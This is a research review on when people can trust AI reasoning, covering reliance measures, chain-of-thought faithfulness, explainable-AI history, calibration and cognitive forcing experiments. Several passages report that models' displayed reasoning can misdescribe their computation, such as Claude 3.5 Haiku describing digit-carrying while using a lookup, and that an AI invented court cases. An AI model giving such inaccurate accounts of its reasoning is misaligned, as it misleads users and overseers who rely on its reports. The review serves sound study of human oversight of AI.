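# Research on trust in AI reasoning: what has been studied and what has not

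## What it means to trust an AI's reasoning

Researchers in psychology, human–computer interaction and machine learning study trust in AI reasoning. They look at people who act on a conclusion that an AI system reached by steps those people often cannot follow. They ask when such people have good grounds for acting on the conclusion, and what would help them tell whether they do.

One example shows most of the difficulty in trusting an AI's reasoning. A solid ball has electric charge spread evenly throughout it, except in a spherical, off-centre cavity, and a student who has finished high school asks an AI system to find the electric field inside the cavity. The system answers that the field has the same strength and direction everywhere in the cavity. Its page of reasoning treats the cavity as a second ball of opposite charge overlapping the first and adds the two fields. The student knows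 what an electric field is and can follow most of the sentences, but could not have solved the problem and cannot tell whether the argument is correct. The answer is right, but a page that wrongly concluded the field was zero might have seemed just as convincing to the student.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates AI answers to physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance examination, and asked whether each answer was correct. The choice of participants matters because someone who can solve a problem doesn't need an explanation, and someone who knows no physics would find every explanation equally hard to follow.

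### The answer, the displayed reasoning and the computation

The student sees an answer and a text, but not the process inside the AI system that produced the answer, and the three are easy to confuse.

The answer is the AI's conclusion, which is right or wrong regardless of the text that accompanies it. Displayed reasoning is the text shown to a user as the AI's reasoning. It can be the full trace, which is everything the system wrote before giving its answer, a summary of that trace, or an explanation that a system wrote after the answer was known. Palod and colleagues showed each kind to a different group of participants. DeepSeek R1 produced the answers and traces, a second model summarized the traces, and a third wrote short explanations of why R1's answers were correct, even when they were wrong. The third model worked only from the question and the answer, yet participants rated its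 explanations the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer (83% of responses) and the traces the least helpful (56.5%).

Which of these a person sees depends on the company. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, the visible text is always a summary written by a different model, and the newer models return no reasoning text unless the developer asks for it. OpenAI also hides its models' raw reasoning from developers. So the student's page is probably a summary or an after-the-fact explanation, unless the system shows its trace, as DeepSeek R1 does.

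A language model is a program that continues a text. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through many layers of arithmetic to compute a probability for every possible next token. It then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write intermediate steps before its answer, which gives it room to try an approach, check it and drop it. According to OpenAI, these steps can take anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens.

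A model calculates each token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already written. Its reasoning trace is therefore part of the computation, as *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out, though later steps may ignore the trace and its content may be wrong. The rest of the computation happens inside the model's layers and isn't shown on the screen.

A model's explanation of its reasoning can differ from the computation that produced its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Part of the model's computation resembled a lookup in a memorised table, for something near 36 plus something near 60, and part resembled calculation. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the standard method of adding digit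 by digit and carrying. That method gives the right answer, but the model's description left out the lookup.

The written reasoning can also be less accurate than the computation behind it. Barez and colleagues describe a trace that gives the longest side of a triangle as 16 instead of 13, then uses 13 without comment to reach the correct perimeter. A reader who used 16 would get the wrong perimeter.

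Researchers call displayed reasoning faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer. For Barez and colleagues, the text must name the factors that mattered and correctly describe how they led to the answer, but it need not record every internal operation. How faithful a trace is seems to depend on the task. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that on questions that mostly call for recall, they could read a model's final answer from its internal states well before the trace revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, the trace matched the internal states more closely. The student's problem is more like the science questions, which is somewhat reassuring if the page is a trace, but less so if it is a summary.

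### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" where the situation is uncertain and the person vulnerable. The agent may be a machine or another person. Both conditions hold for the student, who cannot tell whether the answer is right and loses marks if it is wrong. Vulnerability is hard to reproduce in a laboratory. In the study by Palod and colleagues, participants stood to lose only 25 cents for each wrong judgement. Lee and See take trust seriously because it guides people when a machine is too complex for them to understand completely. They had autopilots and ships' navigation systems in mind, but the same reason applies to AI.

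Reliance is whether a person accepts, changes or rejects the AI's output. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a physician who relies on a medical AI by accepting its predictions. Lee and See connect trust and reliance through a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour if circumstances allow.

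Circumstances often prevent people from relying on a system they trust. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic system and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, or would spend more effort engaging it than it saves. Similarly, the student may think the AI is excellent but not use its answer because the course rules forbid it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, observe that people also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not trust highly. With ten minutes to a deadline and nothing else to hand in, the student may submit an answer that seems to have no more than an even chance of being right. Benk and colleagues use the phrase "reliance without trust" for cases where trust is minimal or absent.

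A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for a record of what people did. The field's vocabulary makes this easy to miss. For example, Palod and colleagues define "false trust" as the share of wrong answers among those that people judged correct, which measures judgements about particular answers. They measured trust as an attitude on a separate seven-point scale.

Trustworthiness, by contrast, belongs to the system. Benk and colleagues name reliability, robustness and transparency among the properties that make it up, and Lee and See equate it with the system's capabilities. Trust should match trustworthiness, and Lee and See call this match calibration. Too much trust leads people to use a system where it fails, and too little leads them to avoid one that works well. In research on AI confidence, calibration instead means agreement between a system's stated confidence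 and how often its answers are right.

People can judge a system's trustworthiness from its record, from how it works, or from what its designers built it to do. Lee and See call these performance, process and purpose. The student has no record of the system's performance on problems of this kind. The page of reasoning is information about process only to the extent that it faithfully describes how the system reached its answer.

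### Accepting more and telling right from wrong

Appropriate reliance usually means accepting an AI's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong output is overreliance, and rejecting right output is underreliance. Accepting less output overall can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance, and accepting more can do the reverse, so a study that measures only one of them can mislead.

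Discrimination is the ability to tell right output from wrong, as distinct from a general readiness to accept output. Suppose an AI gives ten answers, five right and five wrong. An uncritical user accepts all ten, while a selective user accepts four of the right answers and one of the wrong ones. If a study measured only how many right answers each user accepted, the uncritical user would come out slightly ahead, five to four. But the uncritical user shows no discrimination and makes five sound decisions out of ten, the same as someone who rejects everything, while the selective user makes eight.

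The value of discrimination depends on how often the AI is right. If nine of its ten answers are right, a user who accepts everything makes nine sound decisions, while one who accepts four in five of the right answers and one in five of the wrong ones averages eight. Accepting every answer from a very accurate system can therefore produce more sound decisions than moderate discrimination, but it lets every error through. Palod and colleagues made half of their AI answers wrong because, with a near-perfect AI, people who accept everything are nearly always right, and any kind of explanation appears to work. Their results may therefore not apply to systems that err less often.

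Real people fall somewhere between these two users. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, on matters from skin cancer to faked videos. When the AI disagreed with a person's own judgement, people switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. The small gap between these figures reflects weak discrimination between right and wrong advice. Both figures are also low, which reflects a general reluctance to change one's mind. This reluctance hurt people's accuracy because the AI was right in 77% of cases. Berger and colleagues measured both tendencies with signal detection theory, a statistical method for separating how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. However, the AI advice in these datasets was a choice or a probability, and people may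 respond differently to a page of fluent argument.

An explanation may make people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. In a study by Palod and colleagues, participants who saw only an answer accepted 60% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones. Those who also saw an explanation arguing for the answer accepted 74% and 58%, so the gap between right and wrong was also wider, at 16 percentage points instead of 6. These figures are rough because each group had only 25 people, with eight problems each, but they illustrate why a rise in acceptance alone can't show whether an explanation helped or harmed people's judgment.

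In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance confuses how often people follow an AI with how well they choose when to follow it. In some experiments, people with AI help did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should have followed the AI more. By the usual definition, however, their main fault was accepting wrong recommendations, which suggests that they should have followed it less. Guo and colleagues propose measuring the two separately, and only in cases where the person and the AI disagree.

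They also object that the usual count treats all mistakes alike, whether the AI and the person were about equally likely to be right or one was far more likely. The objection is strong in the student's case, because accepting an answer that was very probably right is reasonable even when it turns out to be wrong.

### Four proposals

Four proposals for improving how people rely on AI recur in the research, and each depends on a factual question. One is to train users to know when to rely on an AI, which can succeed only if people adjust what they accept to how well the system has performed before. Another is to show users the AI's reasoning, which is valuable only if it helps them tell right answers from wrong ones. Where advocates present that reasoning as an account of how the system works, its value also depends on whether it actually produced the answer.

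For an AI's stated confidence to help, people need to rely more on its confident answers and less on its doubtful ones. The AI also needs to distinguish which of its answers are more likely to be correct. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows mathematically that a less accurate AI that makes this distinction well can lead its user to better decisions than a more accurate AI that makes it badly.

The remaining proposal is to have a person, a program or another AI check the output itself, without relying on the AI that produced it. This raises the question of whether checking can keep up once the AI is more capable than the checker.

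## How separate research communities came to study the question

The four proposals come from researchers who started with different problems. Psychologists who studied pilots and plant operators wanted people to know when to rely on a machine. Computer scientists turned to explanations because they could not tell why their own programs made certain predictions. Scoring stated confidence comes from weather forecasting, and checking output without trusting its source comes from logic and software engineering. Each group had defined success in its own way before people began asking language models for advice.

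### Operators of automated machinery

Lee and See began their 2004 review with three cases. The cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its automated navigation system had malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted their autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the plane. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

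In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley had already called overreliance "misuse" and underreliance "disuse". They added "abuse", which is when designers and managers automate a job without regard for how well people will then perform. They blamed much disuse on false alarms, which multiply when designers don't account for how rare the fault is. Suppose a fault is present in one of every thousand checks, and an alarm catches 99% of faults but also sounds in 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong. There will be about ten false alarms for every real fault, and operators will soon learn to ignore the alarm.

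Researchers in this tradition aim for trust that matches trustworthiness, but for Lee and See a match on average is not enough. Trust also needs resolution, meaning that large differences in capability should produce large differences in trust, and specificity, meaning that a person trusts particular functions at particular times rather than the system as a whole. A student with specific trust might rely on an AI system's algebra but not on its choice of physical law. Both reviews appeared in *Human Factors*, the central journal for this research.

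An AI system that gives advice is a little different from an autopilot, and researchers borrowed methods for studying it from the psychology of advice-taking. In a typical experiment, a person gives a first answer, sees an adviser's answer and then gives a final one. For numerical answers, the weight of advice measures how far the person moved:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

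Someone who first guesses 100, receives the advice 200 and settles on 130 has given the advice a weight of 0.3.

*A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) describes how these two traditions left researchers with competing measures. Some researchers count how often a person's final answer agrees with the AI's. Others count only how often people switch to the AI's answer after first disagreeing with it. Suppose a person's final answer matches the AI's in eight cases out of ten, but the person had already reached the same answer alone in six of them. The agreement rate is 80%, but the person switched in only two of the four disagreements, or 50%, so the same behaviour looks like heavy reliance on one measure and moderate reliance on the other. Eckhardt and colleagues call the state of the research "rather chaotic and unstructured", and they worry that researchers will copy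 unsound methods without understanding the consequences.

### Opaque classifiers

Early AI systems mostly applied logical rules and could print the steps they had taken. But Gunning and Aha recall in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) that a summary of a system's inner workings often failed to give users the explanation they needed. The systems that replaced these early ones learned from data. A neural network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs has no list of rules to print, only a very large set of numbers.

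In 2016 Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published LIME, a method that explains a single prediction by fitting a simpler model to the classifier's behaviour on similar inputs. Their paper's title began with "Why Should I Trust You?", but Benk and colleagues point out that the three never defined trust. They instead asked people whether they would trust a prediction, or observed which classifier people chose.

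At about the same time, in 2015, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) drew up a research programme on explainable AI, which it ran from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). One of its intended users was an intelligence analyst who receives recommendations from a system that searches huge collections of data, and who must decide which are false alarms.

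From the beginning, DARPA wanted explanations tested on people. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a briefing for prospective applicants, listed a psychological model of explanation as one of two technical areas. Eleven teams later built explainable systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. The evaluation plan compared people using a system with full, partial or no explanations, and added an ordinary system as a control. A system succeeded if users were satisfied, understood it, did their task better and trusted it appropriately. Gunning and Aha held that only experiments on people could show whether an explanation worked, though they accepted that an automatic measure of explainability would be convenient.

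Few others seem to have run such experiments. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of research publications. Leaving out reviews, workshop papers and non-English papers, they found 18,254 papers with terms such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning" in the title or abstract. Only 253 of these also had a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview" in the title or abstract. Three people scored each of the 253, set 16 aside as off topic and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, had tested their method on people.

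The figure is a minimum, because nobody read the other 18,001 papers. The filter would miss abstracts that mentioned a "user study" or "participants" but none of the listed phrases, and papers that reported their experiment only in the main text. The total also includes some papers that use explanations for scientific discovery, where a test on users may be unnecessary. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. But they also cite a review by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one paper in five had an evaluation with users, nearly thirty times the 0.7% share. In two smaller reviews they cite, none of 23 papers and 8 of 25 had one. The true share is therefore probably well above 1%, though still a minority. Explanation researchers publish mainly at conferences on machine learning and human–computer interaction,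 and a method can succeed at machine learning conferences with computed scores and a few examples.

### Forecasters

In 1950 Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed a way to score forecasts such as "a 70% chance of rain". For yes-or-no events, the Brier score is now usually defined as the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry.

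Forecasters do best under this score by being honest. If the real chance of rain is q, a forecaster who states p can expect a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. Both exaggerated confidence and excessive caution make the expected score worse.

Machine-learning researchers studied the same concern in their own systems. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Chuan Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found that newer neural networks were more accurate than older ones but often overconfident. They removed much of this overconfidence by rescaling a network's outputs with a single number fitted on data held back from training.

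Forecasting researchers can measure success without involving users. Anyone with a list of forecasts and outcomes can compute the score, so tests are easy to run and repeat, but they do not show whether people who see a forecast will act on it sensibly. This research began in journals of meteorology and statistics, and studies of neural networks now appear at the main machine-learning conferences.

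### Checkers of programs and proofs

Testing a program shows only how it behaves on the inputs tried. In the late 1960s Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare showed how to prove that a program meets a written specification on every input the specification covers. At about the same time the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn designed Automath, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer could check step by step. A proof checker accepts only steps that follow from fixed rules, so it doesn't matter whether a professor, a student or an AI wrote the proof. Researchers in this tradition count a proof as a success if it passes the check and proves the statement people cared about. They publish mostly at conferences on logic, programming languages and formal verification.

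Much of what people ask of AI has no exact specification, so researchers in AI safety, who study how to prevent harm from advanced AI, approached checking as a problem of supervision. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field's concern to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned about machines far more intelligent than people. In 2016, Amodei, Olah and colleagues turned such worries into a technical agenda in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which listed "scalable oversight" as one of five problems.

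The meaning of "scalable oversight" has shifted. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Amodei and colleagues meant using limited human oversight effectively in training. By 2022, Bowman and colleagues meant supervising "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". Adding reviewers would help if the only problem were a shortage of time, but not if none of them could judge the work. Under the newer definition, oversight succeeds when a weaker supervisor correctly judges a stronger system's output. Safety researchers publish at machine-learning conferences, in preprints and on websites such as the Alignment Forum.

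### A map of research on trust

Benk and colleagues mapped the studies that measure people's trust in AI. They searched five databases for English-language publications from 2000 to 2023 that contained a term for AI, a form of the word "trust" and a term for measurement. Two investigators screened 15,144 articles by title and abstract, and then 1,478 in full. They kept 1,156 that reported empirical research with real participants. They excluded studies of conventional automation and studies that measured only reliance, so the map leaves out many experiments on what people do with AI advice.

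Most of this research is recent. A Google Scholar search for "trust in AI" returned 157 results for all years up to 2017 and 7,310 for 2021 to 2023. Of 1,156 articles, technology-focused fields produced 57.8%, while psychology and the social sciences produced 17.8%. The largest single fields were computer science (15.2%), human–computer interaction (14.8%) and human–robot interaction (12.8%).

Benk and colleagues assigned each article to its corresponding author's country. The United States, Germany and the United Kingdom accounted for just over 56% of the articles, and the Global North as a whole for 80.5%. This limits how far the findings apply, because surveys have found that trust in AI differs greatly between Western countries and emerging economies such as Brazil and India.

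Human factors and ergonomics, a field that developed around pilots and plant operators, contributed only 3.0% of the articles but much of what the others cite. Of the 1,156 articles, 299 (25.9%) cite Lee and See's review. The next most cited works are a 2011 meta-analysis of trust in robots by Hancock and colleagues (16.4%) and a 1995 model of trust within organizations by Mayer and colleagues (14.5%). Parasuraman and Riley's paper appears in 10.0% of the reference lists. Among the articles in the set, the LIME paper has the most citations from all sources, with 9,120 by May 2023. A study of self-driving cars was second, with 700.

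Benk and colleagues also examined which journals and conferences the articles tend to cite together, and found three main clusters:

- **Human factors and ergonomics**, centred on the journal *Human Factors* and also containing work on social robots.
- **Management, technology and economics**, where *Computers in Human Behavior* has the most connections.
- **Computer science**, which includes conferences on human–computer interaction and on fairness and accountability.

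Lee and See's review is one of a few works that connect separate groups of cited articles, but these groups do not appear to share a theory. Of 128 articles read more closely, chosen from the most cited in each discipline, 56 used no theoretical model of trust, and only six drew their hypotheses from one. 84.4% reported a single study, and more than two-thirds measured trust only once. A single measurement cannot test Lee and See's claim that trust changes with experience. Many researchers seem to cite the review for its definition without using the rest of it.

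### Whether the communities read one another

No citation study from 2025 or 2026 appears to cover more than one of the four lines of work. The evidence that they are separate is indirect and comes from reference lists and studies of neighbouring fields.

The reference lists that Benk and colleagues collected support the inference. The ten most-cited works are about automation, robots, organizations and technology adoption. None is about probability forecasting or formal verification, and neither subject forms its own cluster. This is partly because Benk and colleagues included only articles that measured people's trust, but those articles could cite work on any subject.

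In *Knowledge Transfer, Knowledge Gaps, and Knowledge Silos in Citation Networks*, Cunningham and Greene (2024) studied citations in research on explainable AI. They started from 5,119 papers on the subject and added papers linked to more than one of them by citation. They then divided the resulting network of 20,604 papers and 306,668 citations into research areas based on which papers cited each other. Areas in computer science, statistics and psychology had connected the early literature. Recent areas drew on them only to a limited extent, and those in computer vision relied more on other recent work. Research on diagnosing COVID-19 from chest images was among the most isolated areas. Cunningham and Greene cite a review which found that none of the diagnostic models it examined was fit for clinical use, because of flaws in method. Isolation may have contributed to those flaws, but the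 citation counts cannot establish that.

Even researchers who study the insides of language models are divided. *Mechanistic?* (2024) describes complaints that a newer community of interpretability researchers had ignored about five years of earlier work and reinvented existing tools.

Some separation is normal in AI research. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) found that researchers in language processing, machine learning and computer vision cite their own community 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as they would if they chose papers evenly. The gap between AI safety and AI ethics is wide. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 conference papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) classed 95.4% of papers as disengaged from the other field. These figures make separation among the four lines of research more plausible,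 but they measure different boundaries.

Some papers are clear exceptions. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on scalable oversight, cites medical research on automation bias and experiments on explainable AI alongside proposals from AI safety. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) draws on both human factors and explanation research to discuss human oversight. A 2020 article by Zhang and colleagues, one of the six that took their hypotheses from a theory of trust, used Lee and See's ideas to predict how people would respond to an AI's stated confidence and its explanations.

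## The view that people must learn when to rely on AI

Every AI system is sometimes wrong, so users have to decide whether to act on each answer. Researchers who study appropriate reliance argue that this makes the user's choice the decisive step. A clearer explanation or a better confidence score helps only if it changes which answers the user accepts. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, mention lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented. Looking up the cases would have prevented the mistake, regardless of the model's quality.

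Earlier researchers mostly looked for ways to make people accept more advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that this goal is no longer suitable. It suited systems that did narrow, predictable work and almost never erred, and advisers whose interests differed from their clients', such as a financial adviser who earns a bonus for selling certain products. But someone who uses AI to improve their own decisions wants to accept the good advice and reject the bad. A person who accepts all of the AI's advice can never be more accurate than the AI. To achieve synergy, where a person with AI does better than either alone, the person must overrule the AI in at least some cases where it is wrong.

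Schemmer and colleagues assume that many of an AI's errors follow a pattern, in which case a user can learn where to be careful. If the errors follow no pattern, nobody can pick them out, and the best policy is always to follow whichever is more accurate on average, the user or the AI.

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the problem will persist as AI improves, because a more capable system's output is more convincing, which makes its errors harder to detect, and because people will still have to oversee AI for legal and social reasons. This is a good reason to worry about the remaining errors. However, it also makes the proposed remedy harder, since users would have to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones to gain anything over accepting every answer.

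### Scoring a two-step experiment

In the two-step experiment that AI researchers borrowed from the psychology of advice-taking, the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight possible outcomes. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, 20 of which used a procedure of this kind, and found three ways of scoring the outcomes:

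| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial underreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance |
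| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Not counted | Detrimental underreliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

About ten of the studies take the traditional view, which ignores the answer a person gave before seeing the AI's. These studies credit people with appropriate reliance when they were already right and the AI agreed, and count them as overreliant when they were already wrong and the AI made the same mistake, although the AI changed nothing in either case.

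Schemmer and colleagues introduced the appropriateness view to separate these cases, and ten other studies use it. It counts only the four outcomes in which the person's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, or the reverse. When both give the same answer and the person keeps it, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI. When the final answer differs from both, the person relied on neither.

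The dominance view, which Cabitza and colleagues proposed and two studies use, concerns whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the decision. Its terms can be confusing. For example, "beneficial overreliance" means giving up a wrong answer for the AI's right one, which counts as a success under the other two views.

The appropriateness view produces two measures:

relative AI reliance = cases where the person began wrong, the AI was right and the person ended right / all cases where the person began wrong and the AI was right

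relative self-reliance = cases where the person began right, the AI was wrong and the person ended right / all cases where the person began right and the AI was wrong

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a person with perfect discrimination would score 1 on each. Schemmer and colleagues do not expect anyone to manage this, because some errors have no pattern to recognise.

Suppose a doctor and an AI each judge whether 100 scans show a fracture. Both are right on 70 scans, only the AI is right on 15, only the doctor is right on 10, and both are wrong on 5. Alone, the doctor would score 80% and the AI 85%. After seeing the AI's answers, the doctor switches to them in 14 of the 15 cases where only the AI is right, but also in 8 of the 10 where only the doctor was right. The doctor never changes an answer that the AI confirms, so the doctor's final score is 70 + 14 + 2 = 86%.

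The doctor's final accuracy of 86% is higher than that of the doctor or the AI alone. Relative AI reliance is 14/15, or 93%, but relative self-reliance is only 2/10, or 20%, because the doctor abandoned eight correct diagnoses to follow the AI. A more stubborn doctor with the same first answers might switch to the AI's answer in only 7 of the 15 cases and 1 of the 10. This doctor also ends at 86%, with relative AI reliance of 47% and relative self-reliance of 90%. Final accuracy alone doesn't show that the two doctors need opposite advice.

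Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate if the person with AI outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. The person beats the AI if they correct more of its wrong answers than they reject right ones. The first doctor corrects two errors and rejects one right answer, so a doctor can meet this standard while missing most of the errors they could have caught. A doctor who perfectly distinguished the AI's right answers from its wrong ones would have scored 95%.

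The rate of "overreliance" can vary widely depending on how it is defined. Raees and Papangelis give a formula that divides the harmful switches by all initial disagreements, which for the first doctor is 8 in 25, or 32%. Dividing the same 8 switches by the cases where the doctor began right and the AI was wrong gives 80%. If overreliance means agreeing with the AI when it is wrong, the rate is 13 in 15, or 87%.

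The two measures also need to be read together. Schemmer and colleagues asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with an AI that was wrong on half of the 16 reviews. Among the 100 people who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation, relative self-reliance was 72% and relative AI reliance 30%. Schemmer and colleagues took the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But these people switched to the AI's answer 28% of the time when it was wrong and they had been right, and 30% of the time when it was right and they had been wrong. They were reluctant to switch in either case, and barely distinguished right advice from wrong. They had little basis for doing so, since their own first answers were right only 55.5% of the time.

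An intervention can move the two measures in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations that listed features, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. A single score could have shown only an improvement or no change.

### Making people think before they accept

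Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suggest in *To Trust or to Think* that people accept advice they could have recognised as wrong because they rarely examine each recommendation. Examining takes effort, so they form a general impression of the AI's competence and follow a rule of thumb. As a remedy, Buçinca and colleagues borrowed cognitive forcing functions from medicine. These include checklists and diagnostic time-outs, which interrupt a quick judgement at the moment of decision and make the person think.

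The simplest way to do this is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. They can then compare the two, and a disagreement may make them curious about the reason. Delaying the AI's answer could work similarly, because people may form their own hypothesis while they wait and then check the AI's explanation against it. A third design shows advice only on request. People can resist unsolicited advice that contradicts their first idea, but they may be more willing to consider advice they asked for.

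Second opinions help in a different way, by letting users see which cases deserve more thought. Suppose two advisers are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent. They will agree on 68% of the questions, and when they agree they will be right 94% of the time. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. The benefit shrinks if the advisers tend to make the same mistakes, as two copies of one model probably would.

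Training aims to correct users' beliefs before they face a decision. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people are bad at using an AI's success on one task to predict how it will do on another, and that a benchmark score means little to most users. They suggest plain summaries of expected performance, and games for younger users. But Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which forcing functions improved diagnosis more than teaching clinicians about errors in advance. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) add in *Does More Advice Help?* that AI literacy lessons have helped only people with certain characteristics.

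Buçinca and colleagues tested forcing on 199 people recruited online. For each pictured meal, participants chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. In the rest, it suggested replacing an ingredient that was already low in carbohydrates.

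Some participants worked without AI. Others saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a note on how confident the AI was. In the three forcing designs, participants either gave their own answer first, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. Each person used two designs, with 12 scored questions in each, and the AI was wrong on three of the 12. The results for finding the ingredient were:

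| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong answer | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right answers on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing clearly reduced overreliance, but people still did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. Forcing also did not significantly improve overall accuracy. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages imply that people found the right ingredient on roughly 72% of the other questions when they saw the suggestion immediately, and on roughly 67% with forcing. People seem to have missed more good advice with forcing, which offset some of what they gained by resisting bad advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show which works best.

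Forcing also helped some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues split participants by "need for cognition", a measure of how much a person enjoys mental effort. In the higher half, acceptance of the AI's wrong ingredient fell from 77% to 57%. In the lower half it fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Results elsewhere are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) tested a gentler method, in which people see only part of the explanation and have to work out the rest. It reports that the method reduced overreliance in tests on finding the shortest path through a network and correcting spelling and grammar.

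Lu, Wang and Yin warn that forcing can reduce overreliance while increasing underreliance. Raees and Papangelis list four of the 22 studies, including the one by Buçinca and colleagues, as measuring overreliance but not underreliance.

Raees and Papangelis count seven studies with a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five with a negative effect and six with no clear effect, which leaves at least four of their 22 studies uncounted. The positive examples include cognitive forcing and second opinions. The examples with no clear effect include displays of the AI's uncertainty and two common kinds of explanation. The negative examples are mostly circumstances, such as a difficult task, a poor first impression of the AI or people's assessment of their own ability, rather than remedies that backfired. The tally can't be used to judge the size of any effect, because the studies used very different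 tasks and mostly recruited people without relevant expertise.

The standard experiment asks people for their own answer before showing them the AI's, which is itself a forcing function. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that this step may reduce overreliance and anchor people to their first answers, which could explain why their participants seldom switched. People who see an AI's answer immediately, as most chatbot users do, may rely on it more than these experiments suggest. Forcing also helps less when people cannot solve the problem themselves. A student who has to commit to an answer about the electric field in the cavity may only be guessing, and comparing a guess with the AI's answer does little to help the student tell which is right.

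### Trust scores and actual choices

Critics object that much of this research measured trust with questionnaires, which are a poor measure of whether people rely on AI appropriately. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-reported reliance on an AI system accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice. That figure covers both right and wrong advice, so it doesn't measure whether people relied on the system appropriately.

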